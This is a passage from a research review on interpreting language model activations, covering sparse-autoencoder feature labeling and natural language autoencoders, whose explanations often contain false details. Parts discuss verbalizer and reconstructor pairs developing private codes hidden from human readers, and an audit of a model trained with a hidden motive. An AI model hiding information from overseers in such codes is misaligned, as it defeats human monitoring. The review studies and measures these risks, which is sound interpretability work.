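The generic label scores highest when λ is below about 0.49, and the accurate, specific one scores highest between 0.49 and 0.70. Above 0.70, the false label scores highest because its rarity makes up for its poor fit. Vedantam and colleagues' captioning rule had the same weakness, although it used a distractor image instead of general frequency. At λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of a ratio like Chu's explanatory multiplier.

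### Predicting when a feature fires

Unlike MILAN's formula, the method Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 tests whether a label predicts a neuron's response to new inputs. They applied it to neurons in the language model GPT-2. One language model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a label. Another model uses the label to predict when the neuron will fire on other texts, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Researchers now often apply the method to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits an activation into a long list of components, only a few of which are active at once.

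This task has no distractors, so a label can score well without singling out its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in 18 layers of two models. A unique label for each feature would provide 9.5 bits of information about which feature it described, but the experts' labels provided 6.65 bits on average.

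Shared labels may be correct, because many features may respond to plural nouns. But some of the experts' notes include differences that the labels omit, such as firing only in algebra or in scientific contexts. McCann proposes testing a label on pairs of texts, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature. If both features respond to plural nouns, a listener given the label "plural nouns" would choose the right text about half the time. The similar feature serves as a distractor, so this test again rewards distinctive labels.

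A label can also predict a feature's activity without describing anything the network uses. McCann cites two earlier findings of this kind. Huang and colleagues found that labels with high scores don't necessarily predict what happens when researchers intervene on a neuron. Heap and colleagues found that features from language models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones.

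### Training the model that writes the labels

In 2026, researchers began to use a feature's activity as a training signal. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to imitate labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection. The model then wrote several candidate labels for a feature, given the feature's vector. Another model wrote texts to match each label, and the label's score was the highest activation that any of those texts produced in the feature. Two rounds of preference training then taught the first model to favor labels with higher scores.

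The labels improved on more than the measure they were trained on. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, texts written from the label activated the feature 58% of the time, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels. A separate score for how well labels capture the inputs that activate a feature rose from 49 to 68. The labels also became more specific, as a measure of how often dissimilar features get similar labels fell from 15.9% to 3.7%.

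In one example, GPT-5 had written a label for Neuronpedia describing a feature as responding to third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A text written from this label, with verbs like "checks" and "signs", didn't activate the feature at all. The trained model labeled the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text listing such titles activated it strongly. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so GPT-5's label was true of the trigger but far too broad.

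The reward can miss omissions and errors, though. The list of film titles doesn't show whether the feature needs the titles or would respond to "Hates" in any text. Because only the highest activation counts, a label that names one of a feature's three triggers can earn as much as one that names all three. The reward can also fail to penalize a false detail that appears with a true one. If a label mentions both "Hates" and dogs, a text containing both will activate the feature even if dogs are irrelevant. During training, one label changed from naval ships and their specifications to the building, commissioning and fate of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy. Texts written from the new label always activated the feature, but that can't show whether the Royal Navy was essential or just a common subject in such texts.

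Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model only to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, without such a reward. They argue that labels based on examples describe what the examples have in common rather than what the feature represents. But their model learns from labels of this kind, so it can inherit the same mistakes. On one test set, its best version agreed with the existing labels for 56% of features, and Meng and colleagues note that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

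The signal can also come from counterfactual tests instead of texts that activate a feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such tests to choose between explanations of the scores that a reward model gives to other models' answers.

What activates a feature can also differ from what the feature does. He and colleagues separately scored how well their labels described the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the model's output. In the later layers of one model, the labels still described the inputs well but got steadily worse at describing the effect.

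## How much of an explanation trained to rebuild an activation is false?

By most published counts of explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), more than half of the claims that a judge could check against the text were false or unsupported by it. The explanations usually get the subject right but many of the details wrong. NLAs describe a model's whole activation at one point in a text instead of labeling single neurons or features.

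### From an activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from three copies of one language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations, the verbalizer is the explainer, and the reconstructor is the training listener. A round of training has four steps:

1. The target model reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one token (a word or part of a word). They rescale the activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.
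2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token in this prompt. The verbalizer never sees the passage.
3. The reconstructor reads the verbalizer's text and nothing else, and outputs its guess at the activation.
4. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and each earns the reward −‖h − AR(z)‖². Training makes the texts that beat the others in their group more probable. It also adjusts the reconstructor so that its guesses come closer.

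This loop fails if it starts from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, training both models on examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at random points and listed the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list.

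The researchers admit that their prompt is leading, because they ask Claude to imagine what another model is thinking. They also invite Claude to include specific examples from the text. One passage described a purge at the Korean court in 1519 and broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon", the name of the dynasty. Claude's summary gave the date of the arrests and quoted two section headings. Claude could see the passage, but the verbalizer has to learn to write such details from a single vector.

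The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.80 and the reconstructor's error is 0.28, the FVE is 0.65. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE, so progress slows. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

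Training also penalizes the verbalizer for writing text that its warm-start version would have been unlikely to produce. The warm start and this penalty together keep the explanations readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. But the penalty doesn't prevent false statements, just as the reward for fluent English didn't in Lee and colleagues' translation game. If the warm start taught the verbalizer to invent names and quotations, the penalty makes that harder to train away.

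Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, with a verbalizer, a reconstructor, a warm start and a penalty. Chalnev used a different warm start, in which the verbalizer learned to answer questions about activations and to predict the words around them. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Chalnev also found that most of the claims in the resulting texts were false.

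### Every other activation is a distractor

The reconstructor doesn't choose from a list, so training an NLA looks unlike the game with the thrush and the gull. The resemblance appears when one text could describe several activations. The reconstructor can return only one vector, and its best choice is the average direction of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes that text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give the error that remains:

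lowest average error for text z = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Here μ(z) is the average of those activations. If they all point the same way, μ(z) has length 1 and the error is 0. The more their directions differ, the shorter μ(z) is and the larger the error.

Suppose the verbalizer writes the same text equally often for two activations. If the two are 90 degrees apart, their average has a length of 0.71 and the error is 0.59. If they are 20 degrees apart, the length is 0.98 and the error is 0.03. Writing different texts for different activations therefore reduces the error, especially when the activations are far apart. Every activation in the training data acts as a distractor, although training never presents it to either model as one.

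These distractors carry very different penalties. In the example, the penalty for confusing the distant pair is about 19 times that for the close pair. If passages about similar subjects have similar activations, the verbalizer is penalized heavily for describing a Korean chronicle as a recipe but very little for describing it as a different Korean chronicle.

Denamganaï objects that this training never requires a text to rule out another activation. The objection still has force, because a speaker who sees only the target can't adapt the message to particular distractors. It fits both the calculation above, in which the reward for distinguishing an activation is weakest among its closest neighbors, and Denamganaï's experiments. In those experiments, judges who read NLA explanations could usually identify the right conversation, but they could barely tell a true account of it from a false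 one that differed in a detail or two.

### The right dynasty and the wrong book

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations became more informative on five tasks where the researchers knew a fact about the text or the model. One was the test with black squares beside the answers to multiple-choice questions. Scores on the tasks rose during training for NLAs of three Claude models, but some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores show only that the explanations contain the information.

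The explanations can also reveal something investigators didn't already know. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an auditing model try to discover it. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read NLA explanations, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools.

The share of false claims about the text did not improve. It was substantial after the warm start and stayed roughly flat, while the quality of the writing steadily declined. To see which claims were false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA, sort them by how specific they were and compare them with the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the resulting percentages:

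| Kind of claim | Example | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

The examples show what belongs in each category, and the percentages cover all the claims in it. Haiku 4.5 sometimes put a claim in the wrong category, so small differences such as 28% against 24% mean little, but the gap between themes and everything else is much larger.

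False claims were usually related to the text. For example, one explanation said that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the official annals of the Joseon kings, but it didn't.

Bazzani and Mossing give a similar example from their own NLA, trained on the small open model Qwen3-8B. The source text announces an event at which a Korean language program will hand out Cornell gift cards. The explanation places the event at "Loyola Chicago" and attributes it to a student organization from UC Berkeley. It is right about the Korean language, the university setting and the aim of raising awareness, but both universities it names are wrong.

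Other invented details are more loosely connected to the prompt. Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. An explanation of its activation at the end of the first line quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The same explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model did end its rhyme with "rabbit".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading explanations for their themes. They also trust a claim more when it reappears in the explanations of neighboring tokens, because such claims were more often true. These percentages only cover statements about the input text. Nobody has a comparable count for statements about what the model is planning or whether it suspects it is being tested.

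### Useful explanations made mostly of unsupported claims

A single score for "quality" would hide the combination of a correct theme and invented details. Lek and colleagues therefore use three separate judges. All three are the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each sees only what it needs:

- **Utility.** This judge sees the explanation and a question, but not the source text. It answers questions about such things as topic, sentiment, tense and language, picks the true continuation of the text from ten candidates, and predicts whether the target model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
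- **Source support.** This judge sees the explanation and the source text. It splits the explanation into separate claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. A claim is supported if the text states it or reasonably entails it.
- **Writing.** This judge sees only the explanation and counts unclear wording, statements that conflict with each other, and needless repetition.

In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his full name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. The source-support judge marks these names as contradicted. The writing judge has no information about Grizzell but can still detect that the names conflict. The explanation does convey that the text gives somebody's real name, which might be enough to answer a utility question.

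Lek and colleagues applied the three judges to four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and to three that they trained themselves with the same method. The third and fourth columns of numbers here come from the source-support judge:

| NLA | Classification questions right | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
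| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% | 75% |
| Released, Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% | 68% |
| Released, Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% | 55% |
| Released, Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% | 57% |
| Rerun, Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 98% | 84% | 68% |
| Rerun, Gemma-3-12B | 84% | 96% | 78% | 44% |
| Rerun, Apertus-v1.5-8B | 78% | 96% | 81% | 42% |

A judge that guessed at random would choose the true continuation 10% of the time, so the explanations are clearly informative. But in every row, at least three-quarters of their checkable claims lack support. The last column is lower because predictions about the text to come and claims about hidden computation take up space in an explanation, but the judge doesn't count them as supported or unsupported.

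Explanations can score high on utility and low on support because many of the utility questions are broad. A judge can identify the topic of a passage, or rule out continuations on other subjects, from an explanation that gets every name wrong. Lek and colleagues therefore added harder questions about 658 pairs of similar texts. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question might be who lent the book, and an explanation that mentions only that someone lent a book doesn't help the judge answer it.

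Without an explanation, the judge was at chance (50%) on these pairs. With the right explanation, its probability for the correct answer rose to about 60% to 67% after the warm start, depending on the model, and to about 68% to 82% late in training. These percentages are converted from the reported average gains in log-probability. The explanations therefore became better at conveying at least some details, even as the share of unsupported claims grew. Denamganaï's results look less favorable, perhaps because those tests changed only one or two details in an account of a single conversation, while these pairs are separate texts.

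### Flat, rising or improving?

Four groups have now measured how the accuracy of claims changes during training, and their results seem to disagree:

| Measurement | Target models | Judge | What counts against a claim | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | It is false of the text | Roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | The text contradicts it or doesn't support it | Worse |
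| *How robust are natural language autoencoders* | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | It is partly or wholly false, leaving out claims the judge can't decide | Worse: true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 | It is incorrect, leaving out claims the judge can't check | Better at first |

Bazzani and Mossing report that all their evaluations improved during the first 100 of 500 training rounds, after which some kept improving and others stayed flat or declined.

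The definition of "false" can determine whether the share of false claims rises or falls during training. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims after the warm start, and the text supports three, contradicts three and leaves four open. Later in training, the text supports two, contradicts one and leaves seven open. Lek and colleagues' measure rises from 70% to 80% because it counts open claims as well as contradicted ones. A measure that excludes open claims falls from 50% to 33%.

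This can't be the whole answer, since *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also leaves out undecidable claims and still finds a steep decline. The models and the training also differ. That experiment used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's version. Lek and colleagues had a Qwen model write the warm-start summaries, and their NLA for Qwen2.5-7B made unsupported or contradicted claims 84% of the time, compared with 93% for Anthropic's NLA for the same model. So two versions of one method can differ by about as much as the measure changes during training.

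An unsupported claim may also be true. Bazzani and Mossing took prose written between 1700 and 1920, removed passages that stated or directly implied their date, and asked Qwen3-8B which period each remaining passage came from. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately when it read NLA explanations than when it read the prose. The same was true for the age of bloggers and the native language of essay writers. A strict judge might mark a correct statement about an author's native language as unsupported because the essay never states it.

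A claim can be wrong about the text and still reflect something in the activation. A model that reads about Korean royal records may well represent the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", because the two are closely associated. The explanation is still false as written, because it says the text mentions the Sillok. But the 76% to 93% in Lek and colleagues' table does not measure how often an explanation misdescribes the activation.

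### Does the reward cause the false claims?

Many of the claims are false before the reward has any effect. Lek and colleagues report that the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80%, so it must already have been about two-thirds or more after the warm start.

A more likely cause is that the warm start trains the verbalizer to write details it can't recover from the activation. Claude's summaries contain names and quotations from the passage, and a single activation may not preserve them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained simple classifiers to read information from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. After correcting for chance, the classifiers recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18%. A verbalizer trained to include names will write a likely one when it can't recover the real one. Imitating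 Claude's summaries can't be the only cause of false claims, though, because Chalnev's verbalizer had a different warm start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the reward is less likely to directly encourage false claims, because the rate of false claims in their own NLAs stayed flat during training. They had some reason to expect the rate to fall, since deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The lack of improvement is still a problem, because training roughly doubled the FVE without making individual claims about the text more trustworthy.

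Lek and colleagues make the opposite case with a "confabulation index", which they track as the FVE rises:

index = ½ × (share of bad claims now / share after the warm start) + ½ × (writing defects now / defects after the warm start)

Across the checkpoints of each training run, the correlation between this index and the FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. But half of the index measures writing defects, which grew much faster than bad claims. If the share of bad claims rises from 70% to 80% and the number of defects per explanation rises from 0.7 to 1.5, which is close to the reported changes, the index rises from 1 to 1.64. Writing defects account for almost nine-tenths of that increase. The high correlations are therefore mostly evidence that the writing got worse, although the separate measurements show that bad claims increased too.

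A correlation across checkpoints also can't identify a cause. The FVE rises throughout training, so anything else that rises during training will correlate with it. The explanations might also include more details over time without becoming less accurate about any one kind of claim. At Opus 4.6's accuracy rates, an explanation made half of themes and half of details would be 44% true. If details grew to four-fifths of the claims, only 32% would be true, even though accuracy on each kind stayed the same. In that case the reward would increase the number of false claims by favoring specific claims, not by favoring false claims over equally specific true ones.

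A better test is to change the reward while keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible. Lek and colleagues did this with a second method, Flow-NLA, and bad claims increased less. This suggests that the original reward contributes to the increase, though they caution that the runs also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

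## Do the false claims help the listener?

Most false claims seem to help the listener very little on their own. Changing a single specific claim in an NLA explanation usually has little effect on the rebuilt activation. But false claims related to the text's subject help more than unrelated ones, and in small artificial experiments the two models have come to rely on plainly false statements.

### Filler, near misses and private codes

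The title "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which one explanation wrongly placed in a passage about Korean royal records, might be filler that the reconstructor doesn't use, in which case the reward would do little to remove it. It might be a near miss, the wrong book but one that still helps the reconstructor place the activation among those for Korean court history. Or the two models might have come to use the title as a private code for something else, such as any passage full of dates.

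These possibilities predict different results when researchers tamper with the claim:

| If the false claim is | Delete it | Swap it for another false claim | Reword it but keep its meaning | Give the text to a listener trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | No change | No change | No change | Still no help |
| A near miss | Worse reconstruction | Worse if the new claim is further from the truth | Little change | Still helps |
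| A private code | Worse reconstruction | Worse, even if the new claim is just as near the truth | Depends on the code | Stops helping |

Rewording destroys a code that depends on word order or the choice between synonyms, but may not destroy one that depends on what the words mean. For example, if "robin" has come to mean thrushes, a French translation will contain "rouge-gorge", and a reconstructor that can process French may still rebuild a thrush. A separately trained listener is therefore the better test.

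The reconstruction score can't rule out private codes, as Denamganaï proves in a few lines. Let σ be a rule that swaps words one for one, such as "robin" and "thrush", and let σ⁻¹ be the rule that swaps them back. Suppose the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ to everything it reads. For any text z that the verbalizer would have written before, the rebuilt vector is now

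AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

so every reconstruction score stays the same, although an end reader now reads "robin" wherever the verbalizer means a thrush. The penalty for drifting from the warm start can discourage such a swap, but only where the warm-start verbalizer reliably wrote "thrush". Where it was guessing among several birds anyway, the swap costs almost nothing.

### Deleting and rewording

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. The pattern holds on average but is noisy for individual passages, so they call the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

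Related and unrelated false claims would differ in their effect if the related ones were near misses, but not if all of them were pure filler. Šekrst and Geld explain the whole ordering by how near the claims are to the text, and they think true claims matter most only because they tend to be the nearest. Whether a claim is about a theme or a detail may also contribute. Claims about themes were true far more often than claims about details, so the true claims that the researchers deleted probably included more claims about themes. Losing a theme may do more harm than losing a detail, whether or not either is true.

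Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden signals by rewriting explanations. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against codes in wording or order, but weaker evidence against codes in meaning, which can survive such rewrites, as the French robin illustrates.

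Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One summarized the explanation in two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims, among other changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count either result as evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the coherence result suggests that some of the useful information is in or near false claims. The explanation that called Grizzell Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell may be an example. All three names are wrong, but each shares part of its spelling with the real name, so together they may narrow it down better than any one of them would.

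Dingeto ran similar tests on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The score here, r̃, is the similarity between the rebuilt and the true activation, rescaled so that 0 is the average for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match:

| Change to the explanation | Score r̃ | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Mask the function words ("the", "of") | 0.72 | 85% |
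| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 | 4% |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the explanation's general meaning. The reconstructor relies on the content words, but replacing them with words that mean the same thing does little harm.

Dingeto also gave the reconstructor the original passage instead of the explanation. The passage contains the real names and quotations, but it scored only 0.27, while an explanation that gets many of them wrong scored 0.84. Dingeto attributes this partly to the reconstructor having specialized in text written in the style of explanations. A listener trained on one explainer's output can therefore score higher with that explainer's inaccurate text than with an accurate source.

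### A listener from another autoencoder

Denamganaï replaced the listener used in training with one trained for a different model. The reconstructor from Gemma-3-12B's NLA was given the explanations written for Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen's reconstructor was given Gemma's. Each had to distinguish a true account of a conversation from up to eight versions with one or two false claims. The reconstructor turned the explanation and each account into vectors, then ranked the accounts by how close their vectors were to the explanation's.

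The outside reader did no worse with Qwen's explanations than Qwen's own reconstructor, which suggests that Qwen's verbalizer and reconstructor don't share a private code. Gemma's reconstructor did better than the outside reader with Gemma's explanations when the true account appeared in its original wording, so that pair seems to have some conventions of its own. But such conventions don't explain why either pair's explanations were such a poor guide to the truth, because even the pairs' own reconstructors mostly failed.

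The result for Qwen is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen's own reconstructor closed only about 18% of the gap between its score with an unrelated explanation and a perfect score, which leaves little room for an outsider to do worse. Both NLAs also came from Anthropic's recipe, so habits they both picked up from Claude's summaries wouldn't show up as private. The judge in Lek and colleagues' experiments is a useful second check, because it had never trained with any verbalizer and still nearly always chose the true continuation of a text. Much of the information in these explanations is evidently in ordinary English.

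### An autoencoder that started from falsehoods

Zhang and Turner (2026), whose work Denamganaï cites, tested how much a reconstructor depends on explanations being true. Their first NLA, for Qwen2.5-7B, had the normal warm start. For a second NLA, they told Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write something related to them but entirely false. Its verbalizer and reconstructor had their warm start on these statements and then trained on the usual reward.

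| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA almost caught up on reconstruction even though 99.3% of its claims were still false. The reward made it slightly more truthful but made the normal NLA much less truthful.

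Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. One is that a few true fragments are enough for the listener, and most of the other text is close to filler. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, matters far more than the others. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the last paragraphs of Claude's normal summaries, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

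Their other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way the reconstructor can learn. They compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up its teacher's favorite animal from lists of numbers the teacher wrote. Such a regularity could be a near miss or a code, and the experiment can't distinguish them without a separate listener. The instructions to Claude make a near miss more likely, though, because they called for falsehoods related to the passage. For example, one passage recommended manual resistance exercises after a session on a squat machine, and the NLA with the false start described a book about designing exercise programs, which is wrong but on the right subject.

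The researchers also checked whether the reward removes text that is merely useless. They added the same sentence, declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, to every one of Claude's summaries. The sentence disappeared from the explanations within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of training. They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. Carthage still appeared in 9% of explanations after 100 rounds and in 0.6% after 200. Zhang and Turner attribute this to the text's 150-token limit, which means useless words take space from useful ones.

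This is a problem for the idea that false details are pure filler. Filler lowers the reward, and training on the reward quickly removed the Carthage remarks, even when they were part of other sentences, yet false names and quotations survived. The comparison isn't exact, because remarks about Carthage are useless in every explanation, so the verbalizer can learn to drop them all. Names are sometimes right, and the verbalizer may be unable to distinguish those cases from the others.

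These results all come from one small and fairly old model. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produces true claims much more often, although its FVE is lower.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto's main test changes a claim instead of deleting it. Another language model edits the explanation so that one specific claim becomes a false alternative, for example by changing the year 1519 to 1642, and leaves everything else alone. A claim's grounding is the resulting drop in the score:

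grounding of c = r̃(original text) − r̃(text with c changed)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. Even a false claim is grounded in this sense if the reconstruction depends on it.

The edits have to be small. One editing model changed only the intended claim in 68% of its edits, and its oversized edits made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. Dingeto used a different model, which got 99% of its edits right.

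Among 1,517 specific claims in the released Qwen explanations, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Even the lowest threshold was above random noise. So for almost every specific claim, the reward would have been nearly the same if the verbalizer had written something else.

Dingeto treats the figure of about 2% as a lower bound because, in a control, the test detected only 28% of topics that the activation was known to encode. If it were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share would be about 2.1/0.28, or 7.5%, but the control concerned topics, so this is only a rough guide. Repetition may also hide a claim's influence. If an explanation refers to Korean history five times, changing one reference will have little effect, even though the five together matter a great deal. That would reconcile the 2% with the collapse when Dingeto masked all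 the content words.

The activation often doesn't seem to contain the correct detail. For 316 false claims whose true value was a single token, Dingeto applied the model's output layer to the activation to see which tokens it would predict. The true value was among the top 50 tokens in 0.6% of cases, and in only 10% several layers later.

Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer directly for grounded claims. The score rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the measure counted, but the separate audit found no improvement. Selecting the most truthful of five explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

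### Private codes in invented stories

Dingeto trained small models from scratch on stories made from templates, in order to know exactly what an activation could contain. Each story names a person, a place and an object, then an activity and an ending. The researchers' reading point comes after the first three details and before the last two. An activation there can't contain the activity or the ending, because the model hasn't processed them yet.

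In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation begins "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror", and its score is 0.94, almost perfect.

| Claim | Correct answer | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place: market | forest | 0.10 |
| Object: mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| Activity: paint | juggle (not yet mentioned) | 0.14 |
| Ending: shell | bead (not yet mentioned) | 0.00 |

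The reconstruction depends on the false details (the market, the mirror and the painting) and hardly at all on Mia, a true one. The painting matters most, although the activation can't contain any information about the activity, so the verbalizer must have been using the word "painting" to convey something else.

Such wording appeared in all five standard training runs, across this kind of story and another set in a marketplace. In the affected parts of the template, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

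A false claim on which the score depends could still be close to the truth, so Dingeto used a reconstructor that hadn't been trained on this verbalizer's output. The share of grounded claims in the places where codes had appeared fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse at interpreting text. The result was similar when the new reconstructor was trained on differently worded templates.

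The template probably encourages codes because it makes the verbalizer name one of eight activities and one of eight endings, even though it can't know either. The verbalizer can use the 64 combinations, or 6 bits, for anything that improves the score. A verbalizer that writes free text doesn't have to mention an activity, although a warm start on summaries full of names may create a similar habit.

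### Training the target model instead

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. During training, simple linear classifiers try to read those facts from one layer, and the model trains to make them succeed as well as to predict text:

total loss = language-modeling loss + w × classifiers' loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts. The classifiers are trained on facts about the text, so two models can't satisfy them with a private code. An earlier attempt trained the activations to resemble their own reconstructions, which erased information that had been readable before.

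In the artificial stories, new classifiers could read every chosen fact, and the model's language-modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (units of prediction error). New NLAs trained on these models gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in five runs. For Mia's story, the explanation now included the forest and the compass, and changing either lowered the score by about a third. The activity and the ending were still guesses, but changing either did not affect the score. By contrast, the score under standard training had depended on the painting.

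The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The chosen content was whether each of 64 common content words had appeared recently. The extra loss was about 0.010 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero, and new classifiers could then read the words almost perfectly. When the NLA named a word, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. Wording that was grounded but false became less common, though it didn't disappear. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the remaining gap between what the classifiers could read and what the verbalizer wrote.

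For this model, Dingeto suggests checking the explanation with a classifier. Given a true and a false claim about the chosen words, the classifier rated the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP.

RECAP covers only the facts that researchers choose in advance, and they can't add it to a finished model without further training. Protecting 512 words instead of 64 raised the extra loss to between 0.14 and 0.20 nats. When Dingeto continued training without the classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, though applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP also shows only what an activation stores, which can include true, readable facts that the model doesn't use.

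### Guesses from the verbalizer's own knowledge

None of these tests shows where a false detail came from. The verbalizer is itself a language model with broad knowledge of the world. If an activation conveys only "Korean royal records", the verbalizer can supply the title of a famous chronicle without reading that title from the activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) studied this in two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without special training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. On six common tests, such as naming a country's currency, LIT averaged 64% with Llama-3.1-8B. The same model also averaged 64% when given the original text instead of an activation. High scores on these tests therefore don't show that a verbalizer's answers draw on information in the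 target model.

They then taught a target model facts about invented people, such as their country and favorite food. When each person's facts fit their name, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, apparently because it was guessing from the names. With made-up countries and foods that the verbalizer had never encountered, both methods scored zero.

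In the reverse test, the verbalizer had learned about the invented people and the target hadn't. LIT was still right 27% of the time on average across the six kinds of fact, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values. Even when both models had learned the facts, a simple classifier trained to read them from the activations averaged only 25%, so the verbalizer may have been answering from activations that contained little information about them.

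NLAs are trained differently, and Li and colleagues didn't test them. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of its target, so the two usually share the same knowledge. This makes the verbalizer's guesses better, but also harder to distinguish from information it reads from the activation. In Anthropic's test with a hidden motive, the verbalizer started from the model under investigation, and its explanations sometimes named an invented Oxford study from that model's training data. The name could have come from the verbalizer's weights. But explanations from an NLA for a later layer mentioned only particular biases, not the idea of biased reward models, which suggests that the activation at least influenced what the verbalizer recalled.

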